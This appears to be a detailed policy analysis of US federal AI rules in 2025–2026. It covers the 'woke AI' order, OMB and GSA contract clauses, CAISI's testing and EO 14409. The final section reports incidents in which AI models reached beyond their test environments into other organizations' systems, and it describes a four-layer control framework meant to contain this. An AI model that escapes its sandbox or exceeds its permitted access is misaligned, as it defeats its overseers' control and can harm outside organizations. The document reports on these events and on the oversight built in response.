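| Favor the case for inclusion | Yes | Complies on Rozenshtein's reading, but an agency could disagree |
| Favor the case for separate categories by sex | No | Breaches ideological neutrality |
| Tell users that science has settled how large any physical advantage is | Yes | Breaches truth-seeking if reliable evidence conflicts |

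If the employee had instead asked for an essay arguing for one side, the model could have written it without breaching neutrality, because the employee would have prompted the judgment.

As written, the order treats a hidden instruction to favor inclusion the same as a hidden instruction to favor separate categories. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit group, doubted that officials would treat them alike. In a news report carried by Jewish World Review, he argued that the order itself is not neutral, because it rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints and no right-leaning ones. The concepts in his objection, such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", appear in the order's statement of purpose, not in its principles. But the principles do name DEI and no conservative counterpart.

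A developer could disclose everything the order mentions and still supply a chatbot that gives heavily biased answers. xAI, for example, publishes Grok's system prompts. DiResta recounted that one version from the summer of 2025 told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok ended up calling itself "MechaHitler". Officials who want to know how a model behaves have to test it as well as read its prompt.

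As written, the order is about content rules, and none of these clauses mentions misuse safeguards, usage restrictions or severe-risk testing. A chatbot that declines a factual question about explosives is not answering falsely, though an official might try to stretch the truth-seeking requirement to cover it.

### National security systems and termination costs

The order tells OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for LLMs in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, weapons and military command. These LLMs are not automatically exempt. The order still applies to LLMs in the Pentagon's ordinary office software, because its definition of an agency includes the military departments.

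Every LLM contract an agency signs after OMB's guidance must require compliance with both principles. If a vendor breaches that term and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for "decommissioning costs". Agencies must also add these terms to existing contracts where practicable.

The order does not define or cap decommissioning costs. They would presumably include removing the model from the agency's systems, and they could easily exceed what the vendor earned. Hickok notes that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok to the government for $0.42 per agency. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions of selling the government a model that is not truth-seeking were "pretty harsh".

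Only the government can enforce the order, which gives nobody else a right to do so in court. Hickok's organization and other civil society groups told OMB that Grok violated the order, citing Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust denial talking points. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. This isn't necessarily favoritism toward xAI, though critics could see it that way. Hickok describes lenient treatment of existing contracts in general, and OMB's guidance, issued on December 11, 2025, was only three months old when she wrote.

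### Why the government may choose what it buys

Trump's order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". It says only that the government has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This distinction between regulating and buying rests on the government speech doctrine. The First Amendment prevents the government from suppressing private opinions, but the government may express its own and choose products that suit them. For example, an agency that orders a training manual can decide what the manual contains, and an author it rejects can't claim censorship.

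Rozenshtein relies mainly on *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 Supreme Court case. The Court let the government run a family-planning program that refused to fund abortion counseling, even though doctors have a First Amendment right to provide it. MLex, a regulatory news service, applied the same principle to the order, saying that the government cannot ban certain types of speech by law but can send a message through its spending.

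### The First Amendment objection

The usual objection relies on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. Nobody has a right to a government contract, but the government may not use contracts to make people give up rights it could not take away by law. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The requirement reached beyond the funded program and dictated what the groups had to profess as their own belief.

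A rule limited to the models that agencies buy looks like *Rust*, but one that also covered the chatbots the same companies offer to everyone else would look like the 2013 case. Rozenshtein reads the order as covering only models sold to the government, so a company could still sell the public a "woke" model. He recalled that people had feared a broader rule before the signing.

The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicts that the order will also change public chatbots, by making companies conform to the administration's ideology and degrading access to information online. Developers often build several products on one trained model, and the order concerns how an LLM was "developed". If a company changed its training to satisfy an agency, ordinary users could get the changed model too.

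Rozenshtein thought this unlikely, because developers can easily give different customers different system prompts, while steering a model through its vast training data is hard. Hall and his colleagues found that a short instruction reduces perceived slant, which supports Rozenshtein's view. DiResta was less sure about fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's behavior. Rozenshtein accepted that large effects on ordinary users would give challengers a stronger case, but they would still have to answer the argument that a company that changes its public model to save money has made a business decision.

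A separate objection is that the requirements are vague. Brookings cites Justice Antonin Scalia's warning in a 2015 case that vague laws invite arbitrary power, and argues that developers can only guess what will satisfy the government. As an example, it gives letters in which Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, complained to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta that their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey wrote that the answers appeared to disregard "objective historical facts". Such a ranking is largely a matter of opinion, but an official who thought like Bailey could treat an unwelcome opinion as a breach of the truth-seeking requirement.

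Defenders can reply that Scalia was writing about a criminal sentencing law. Courts tolerate vaguer standards when the government is spending its own money. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the National Endowment for the Arts to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. The order also gives vendors time to fix a breach and directs OMB to allow them latitude. This reply is weaker for decommissioning costs, which resemble a penalty more than a lost grant.

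Rozenshtein concluded that the order is probably constitutional and its principles "normatively reasonable (if imperfectly articulated)", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). But R Street, which had praised Vance's speech, warned of government overreach. WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* compared the order to China's efforts to mold AI to its ruling party's values. The comparison leaves out the important difference that China's rules apply to chatbots offered to the public, while Trump's apply to federal purchases.

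Based on the text alone, Rozenshtein's argument is more convincing. A challenge would be stronger if officials enforced the principles against only one side, or ended a contract because they disliked what a company had said in public. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects government contractors from that kind of retaliation.

### The December 2025 order on state laws

On December 11, 2025, the day OMB issued its guidance, Trump signed another order that used the same argument against state AI laws. Its main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it claimed might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws. It also threatened states that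 have such laws with the loss of some federal broadband money, much as the Action Plan had suggested.

Commerce's list was to include laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that make developers disclose information in ways that would violate the First Amendment. The second category extends the free-speech argument from content rules to disclosure rules. States have relied on disclosure to deal with severe risks. California's September 2025 law, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The July order, by contrast, let developers comply through disclosure.

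A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the plan depends on persuading courts, Congress or agencies with the necessary legal powers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, analyzed a leaked draft in November and called it "aggressive and controversial". He found the signed version nearly the same in substance and concluded that his analysis of its legal problems still applied.

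## How the order became contract terms for AI vendors

Trump's July 2025 order required agencies to write the Unbiased AI Principles into their LLM contracts, but it supplied no contract language. OMB, the White House budget office, had to turn the principles into instructions for agencies, which then had to write the contract clauses. The wording changed considerably in the process. The Energy Department wrote a stricter neutrality rule than the order's, while the government's main purchasing agency eventually dropped its ban on ideological judgments.

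### OMB's memorandum

OMB director Russell Vought gave agencies their instructions on December 11 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He copied both principles from the order but left out "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas". He also exempted national security systems, which the order had left to OMB's judgment, but encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable.

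The memorandum, M-26-04, covers every LLM that an agency buys, including one inside a larger software product. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own paperwork. It also does not govern federal work on general standards for testing AI, so it does not affect severe-risk testing.

Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for at least four things:

- the acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
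- a model, system or data card, which summarizes the training, the known risks and the test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles, for which an ordinary inbox is enough

An agency can ask for more information if the planned use seems to warrant it, and Vought suggested that chatbots serving the public might. The additional information includes system prompts, the vendor's bias tests and their results, any training done outside the United States, and the kinds of output that safety filters block. It also includes changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. That would cover both the European Union and American states, whose AI laws Trump attacked in a separate order the same day. The vendor only has to disclose these changes and doesn't have to undo them.

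Vought kept the order's qualified protection for model weights. Agencies should avoid demanding them "where practicable", which leaves an agency room to insist. When an agency gets a model under a free, open-source license, there is often no vendor to sign a contract. Vought made the contract requirements optional for these models but told agencies to check them against the principles before using them.

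Vought told agencies to label the relevant disclosure requirements "material to eligibility and payment". The label makes it easier for an agency to end a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. It may also expose vendors to the False Claims Act, under which a company that knowingly deceives the government about a material requirement can owe triple damages. But the Supreme Court held in 2016 that a label alone doesn't make a requirement material. If an agency knew about violations and kept paying, that would be evidence that the requirement wasn't material.

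Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report violations. Where practicable, they must amend existing contracts before extending them. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, but the order has no expiry date.

### The Energy Department's stricter clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated May 8, includes a complete contract clause that applies where AI is a predominant part of what the department is buying. The department left out its "management and operating" contracts, under which outside organizations run most of its national laboratories, because it had not yet worked out how to apply the principles to research.

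The order's neutrality principle depends largely on what developers intend and disclose, but the Energy Department's clause applies to results, whether or not anyone intended them. Under the clause, an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

A developer whose chatbot leans left only because of its training data has a good defense under the order but not under the Energy Department's clause. The clause also makes no exception for a slant that the developer discloses in its system prompt, although such disclosure would probably satisfy the order on Rozenshtein's reading. Read literally, the clause prohibits the default behavior that researchers have measured in most leading models.

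The department also kept some of the older kind of work on bias. Vendors must test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", and officials must consider civil rights before they ask for bids. The letter mentions the government's duty to serve all citizens "equitably", a word from the Biden order. An order against "woke AI" therefore led one department to require tests for demographic bias. The two are compatible, because a model can serve one group worse than another without taking a political position.

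A vendor must recheck its system every year and give advance notice of significant changes to its safety policies or content moderation. If the department finds systematic bias, the vendor must fix it at its own expense. If it misses the deadline, it can lose payment, get a poor rating in the performance records that agencies consult before awarding contracts, and eventually lose the contract. The same terms apply to its subcontractors at every level.

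Other departments have written their own rules. HUD, the housing department, issued an instruction for applying M-26-04 to its AI purchases. A vendor with several federal customers may therefore have to satisfy several versions of the same two principles.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through. Its Multiple Award Schedule works like a catalog of approved vendors, so a standard clause in it could apply to far more companies than one department's letter. GSA published its first draft of an AI clause on March 6, 2026, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026).

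GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered much more than neutrality. It dealt with who owns government data, banned all foreign AI components and made the main contractor responsible for companies further up the supply chain. It also restored the reference to DEI that Vought had dropped and omitted the order's exceptions for judgments that users prompt or can easily discover. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), contractors objected to the draft's breadth, its ban on foreign components and the government's nearly unlimited license to use their products.

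GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and asked for comments by August 3. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two drafts. The new one applied only where an LLM would process government data, and it replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of American models. It no longer required contractors to reveal model weights, source code or trade secrets. This protection was firmer than Vought's, which applied only "where practicable". The new draft kept both principles but dropped the mention of DEI.

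The second draft still drew more than 75 comments. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that the many vendors selling products built on someone else's model generally can't guarantee that the model is neutral. PSC (2026), another contractors' group, said the obligations on developers of open-weight models were unworkable. Anyone can download these models' weights, so a developer may not know that a federal contractor is using its model. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

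Unlike companies, which worried about promising something they couldn't deliver, civil liberties groups disliked the principles because they worried about what officials might do with a vague promise. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined the Center for Democracy and Technology and two other groups in asking GSA to delete the requirements as ill-defined.

GSA released the final text of the clause at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to the Schedule contracts on November 6. The clause is formally a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own regulations that stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

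| Subject | March draft | June draft | In force from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to make the system truthful | Contractor ensures that developers follow the principle | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Neutrality | No favoring of "dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No favoring of "ideological dogmas" | No such ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
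| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Vendor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | Vendor pays up to a cap, after notice and a failure to fix the problem | Vendor pays at most 25% of the affected order |

The vendors won most of what they had asked for. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But GSA couldn't repeal the order, which still binds the agencies that use GSA's contracts. If asked, vendors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the final clause offered less opportunity for "political weaponization", though he said an official could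 still try to coerce a vendor.

### Refusals and usage restrictions

The March draft would have affected safety measures that the order never mentions. It gave the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's or developer's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic, which had fought the Pentagon over a similar "all lawful uses" term.

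These provisions would have overridden many usage restrictions. For example, an agency could have used a model for lawful surveillance even if the developer's policy forbade it.

The effect on misuse safeguards is less clear. GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent could presumably have stayed if it was trained into the model. But developers also use separate filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and an agency could have argued that the vendor had to switch these off, since doing so changes no weights. The draft also let an agency and a vendor agree on different license terms for a particular order, so a vendor with some bargaining power might have kept its restrictions.

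GSA removed both provisions in June. The revised license covered only the purposes of the contract and the features the vendor sells commercially. On the natural reading, an agency would get the same product as other customers, with the same refusals.

Will's account of the final clause does not mention the ban on refusals being restored. But the clause overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley. A usage restriction seems safe as long as it doesn't conflict with the clause, which is mostly about data. An agency can still negotiate broader rights in its own contract.

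The final clause supports safeguards in one respect, by requiring a vendor to tell the government within seven days about any significant change that weakens its model's "safety guardrails". The Energy Department's clause requires notice before comparable changes. Neither clause forbids a vendor from weakening its safeguards.

### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon issued its guidance on the principles on October 20, 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for new policies. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that John Tenaglia, a senior contracting official, had told the military services that compliance was mandatory. He sent them three templates. The office that wants an AI system uses the first to choose which disclosures to require. The second lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third provides language for the contract.

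The services can adapt all three to the purchase and its risks. OMB exempted national security systems, so the guidance matters most for ordinary office software, although OMB encouraged agencies to go further. Vendors show compliance mainly by handing over documents.

### What one vendor must hand over

Suppose that a small software company builds a chatbot on a large developer's LLM and sells it to a civilian agency for $200,000 under a contract with GSA's final clause. The process would go roughly like this:

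1. **Bid.** The company submits the developer's acceptable use policy and model card, its own user guide and an address for complaints. If the public will use the chatbot, the agency may also ask for the system prompt, a description of the filters, bias test results and an account of how the company modified the developer's model.
2. **Award.** The company passes the relevant terms on to subcontractors that handle government data. It collects their written assurances and keeps a record of how it vetted them.
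3. **Use.** The company reports any serious violation of the clause within 72 hours and any major weakening of the guardrails within seven days. The government can run automated tests on the chatbot.
4. **Complaint.** An employee reports that the chatbot lectured her about politics when she asked for a summary of a housing report. The agency can suspend the chatbot at once, whether or not the company agrees that anything went wrong.
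5. **Termination.** If the agency ends the order for cause, the company owes at most $50,000 in decommissioning costs, on top of the business it loses.

A reseller has written little of the paperwork in the first step and depends on the developer to supply the policy, the card and any test results. Vought acknowledged that what a reseller can disclose depends on the developer's cooperation. A large developer already publishes most of these documents for its other customers. The cost of complying therefore falls more heavily on small vendors, even though the administration's vice president had warned that safety regulation favors incumbents.

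The 25% cap also leaves vendors with almost no liability for decommissioning when their prices are very low. If an order for Grok at xAI's price of $0.42 per agency came under the new clause, xAI would owe at most about ten cents.

### Why neutrality is hard to verify

None of these agencies has published a test that a model must pass to count as neutral. OMB mentioned one method, the prompt pair, as an example. A tester gives a model two requests that differ only in political direction, such as one for an essay defending stricter gun laws and one for an essay attacking them, and compares the answers. If the model writes the first essay without warnings but fills the second with them, that is fairly good evidence of slant.

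Many cases are harder because someone has to decide which requests are equivalent and how large a difference is acceptable. The two principles can also conflict. A model that gave equal support to the claims that vaccines do and do not cause autism would look balanced on a prompt-pair test but fail the truth-seeking principle.

Agencies can't rely on research for an agreed measure of political slant, because results depend on the type of test and on who the user appears to be. A vendor and an agency using different tests in good faith could reach opposite conclusions about whether a model is biased.

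The Energy Department expects vendors to use test suites it has approved, but it sets no pass mark. GSA reserved the right to use its own benchmarks, and the March draft did not require it to reveal them. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train its model to do well on only those questions. But a vendor can't prepare for a standard it has never seen, and it can hardly dispute the result. In June GSA agreed to disclose enough for a vendor to understand a finding against it.

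The wording of the final clause doesn't clarify much. Corynne McSherry, the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported testing models for bias but told Will that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared officials could apply the phrase to any content they disliked. Tillipman called the requirement to follow the principles unworkable "both technically and contractually".

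In practice, compliance rests mostly on documents. This makes some sense for the order's own neutrality principle, because a system prompt or training instructions can be good evidence of what a developer intended. Documents are much weaker evidence of compliance with the Energy Department's rule, which depends on how the system behaves.

### How strong the incentive is

The contract terms give vendors a strong incentive to produce the paperwork. A model card takes little effort to supply, an agency can easily see when one is missing, and a bidder without one may be ineligible.

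The incentive to change how a model behaves is weaker. A self-interested vendor would make a change if it cost less than p × L, where p is now the chance that an agency finds a violation and acts on it, and L is what the vendor would lose as a result. L could be large, especially if a bad performance record hurt the vendor's chances with other agencies. But without an agreed test, p is probably low for an ordinary degree of slant, and GSA's cap has also reduced L.

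Vagueness could have the opposite effect on a cautious company. If p depends on who is looking, a vendor has reason to worry more about the few answers most likely to anger an official than about its model's average slant. It could make the model more balanced, make it more flattering to the administration, or have it decline political questions. Declining is easy and would avoid most "unsolicited ideological content".

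Little enforcement is publicly known, so it is unclear which of these incentives dominates. Neither Will nor Harper, reporting in October 2026, mentioned an agency refusing or ending a contract under these terms. Such cases may still exist, because agencies seldom explain publicly why a bidder lost. Civil society groups made the best-known complaint, about Grok, but the administration still expanded its use of the model. Anthropic lost federal business over its usage restrictions, which the Unbiased AI Principles don't mention.

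## How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and what it tests

The contract clauses deal mainly with what a chatbot tells its users. A small office in NIST, the former AI Safety Institute (AISI), tests whether a model could help someone break into a computer or make a pathogen. The censorship argument affected this office too. In 2025 the Commerce Department took "safety" out of its name, but the office kept testing models. In 2026 the White House took much more interest in the results and stopped the office from publishing most of them.

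### The Institute before the new name

In early 2025, AISI's employees were not invited to the Paris summit, where Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". A week later, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the Institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. These are mostly recent hires, and the Institute would have had many because it was little more than a year old.

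In March, NIST sent a revised research agreement to members of the Institute's consortium, the companies, universities and nonprofit groups that help it develop tests. Will Knight first reported the change in *Wired* on March 14. In the earlier version, NIST had encouraged members to find and fix discriminatory behavior in models. The new version no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". In it, NIST asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

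The deletions from the consortium's agreement came four months before the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to make similar ones from its Risk Management Framework. The agreement covered only work for the consortium, so a university could still study discrimination on its own. But the deletions went further than the censorship argument justifies, because they included "AI safety", which also covers tests for weapons risks.

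### What changed on June 3, 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on June 3. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators.

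Lutnick's claim is hard to defend as a description of AISI, which had no power to limit anyone. He may have been thinking of the Biden order's reporting duty, but that did not require a model to suppress any opinion either.

The tasks listed in the same release are much closer to AISI's old work. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick made national security the main reason for testing, although he had complained about the "guise of national security".

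The department may have chosen "demonstrable" to exclude more speculative dangers that the Biden order had covered, like a model escaping human control. But the words "such as" leave some room for risks the department didn't list. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models, was also still CAISI's head of AI safety in 2026.

Other tasks were new or more prominent. CAISI was to compare American models with those of adversaries, and to check the adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and "malign foreign influence". It would also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

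| | AISI, to June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Develop standards for testing AI and evaluate the most advanced models | Serve as industry's main contact in government for testing, and "evaluate and enhance" American innovation |
| Main risks tested | Hacking, biology, weak safeguards | Hacking, biology, chemical weapons, weaknesses in foreign models |
| Work abroad | Cooperation with similar institutes | Joint tests with Britain, plus opposition to foreign regulation |
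| Agreements with developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well, from May 2026 |
| Staff | A new office, exposed to the firings of February 2025 | Less than a third of its British counterpart's staff in 2026 |
| Budget | Congress set aside up to $10 million for 2024 | $10 million from Congress for 2026, plus about $5 million a year from a loan |
| Publications | Evaluations of American models before release | Evaluations of Chinese models, among others, until officials halted most reports in June 2026 |

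People immediately disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented it as a continuation of the Institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) argued in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the "one-letter shift" marked a move from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation and speed.

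For the first year, the record mostly supports MacKenzie. AISI had set up a taskforce called TRAINS, which brings in experts from the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies to test models for national security risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce kept growing under CAISI. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Carvao was right about the priorities in the announcement, but they don't necessarily change the testing itself.

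### Mythos and the May 2026 agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as excelling at finding weaknesses in software. Network defenders can use that ability to repair flaws, but attackers can use it to break in, so Anthropic held back a general release. It gave selected companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, access for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing.

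The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, reacted quickly, holding two meetings with companies and trade groups in late April. It was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the administration seemed to be reconsidering safety measures it had "once shrugged off".

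The next day, May 5, Commerce announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios called this a sharp change from putting rapid innovation first "without guardrails". That description fits the White House better than it fits CAISI, which had never stopped testing. The Action Plan had also recommended tests for hacking and weapons risks nine months before Mythos was known outside Anthropic.

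Mythos probably made senior officials treat these risks more urgently. The timing suggests it, reporters with sources in the administration drew the connection, and the policy that followed was almost entirely about hacking. Mythos also made the censorship argument less relevant, because a model that can find holes in a bank's software is dangerous whatever its politics. And since Mythos came from an American company, officials couldn't treat the problem as one of Chinese models alone.

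### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on advanced models on May 21 but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. David Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. On June 2 Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

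The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instructs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This threshold is based on what a model can do, which is more sensible than the Biden order's threshold for computing power, but unlike that one, it is not public.

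Under the order, agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model.
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government can together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

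The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to hospitals and banks on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1. If the government used the full period, it would get the model on August 2, two months before the public. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period.

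Developers are not required to take part. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. It sets no pass mark and does not specify what happens if a model does alarmingly well on the tests. It is weaker in one respect than the Biden order, which required developers to report their own test results.

The order does not name CAISI. The three lead agencies consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The choice made some sense, because CAISI's job was to lead unclassified evaluations and the NSA knows far more about hacking. But the order's tests don't cover biological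 or chemical weapons, so those risks remained with CAISI, which was losing influence.

The choice of agencies also has problems. The Brennan Center points out that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centers as assessors, since they don't depend on developers for money. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies can't currently tell who qualifies or why.

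The administration finished the framework almost on time. On August 3 an official confirmed it was final and said the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government had not published it, so outsiders could not tell what participating developers had agreed to do.

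### Directors, money and the end of public reports

While the White House was building this new process, CAISI struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, which had quarreled with the Pentagon earlier in the year. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported. Fall's departure was officially a resignation, but Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, called it both a resignation and an ouster in the same letter.

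CAISI also has very little money, about $15 million for 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest is half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much, and the difference seems to affect results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its sister model, Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the public can't know.

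In May, Commerce removed a web page describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo described this as a pause while agencies carried out the new order. The pause evidently lasted into November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the office had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent leader.

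Secrecy can be justified because a detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out might help an attacker choose a tool, and because secret tests are harder to game, as with GSA's benchmarks. But NIST had published useful results on Claude and o1 without giving hackers instructions, and officials could presumably have removed sensitive details instead of stopping the reports.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise in a letter to the White House but asked it to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that public findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. CAISI had published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

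In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Khanna complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had objected to censorship in AI, and its Action Plan had specifically asked for this research.

The halt had a few exceptions. In late July, NIST's website published a preliminary assessment by CAISI and the British institute of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. This exception concerned a foreign competitor, and British involvement may have made it possible.

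CAISI also had little influence on the biggest decisions of the summer. The Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Mythos and Fable offline, and the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access. Transformer favors a stronger CAISI, but its account is consistent with the order Trump signed in June, which left CAISI out.

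### The September accord and the "Super Intelligence" order

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organizations' systems. On September 29 Trump responded with another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it.

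The accord says that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend), including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. They should also keep the model from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
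2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is much like the Biden White House's 2023 commitments in form, which also had no penalties. Its content is narrower, since Mascellino's account mentions none of the 2023 tests for bias and discrimination. By then, the Trump administration had separated severe-risk testing from content rules, which its own officials had often conflated in 2025.

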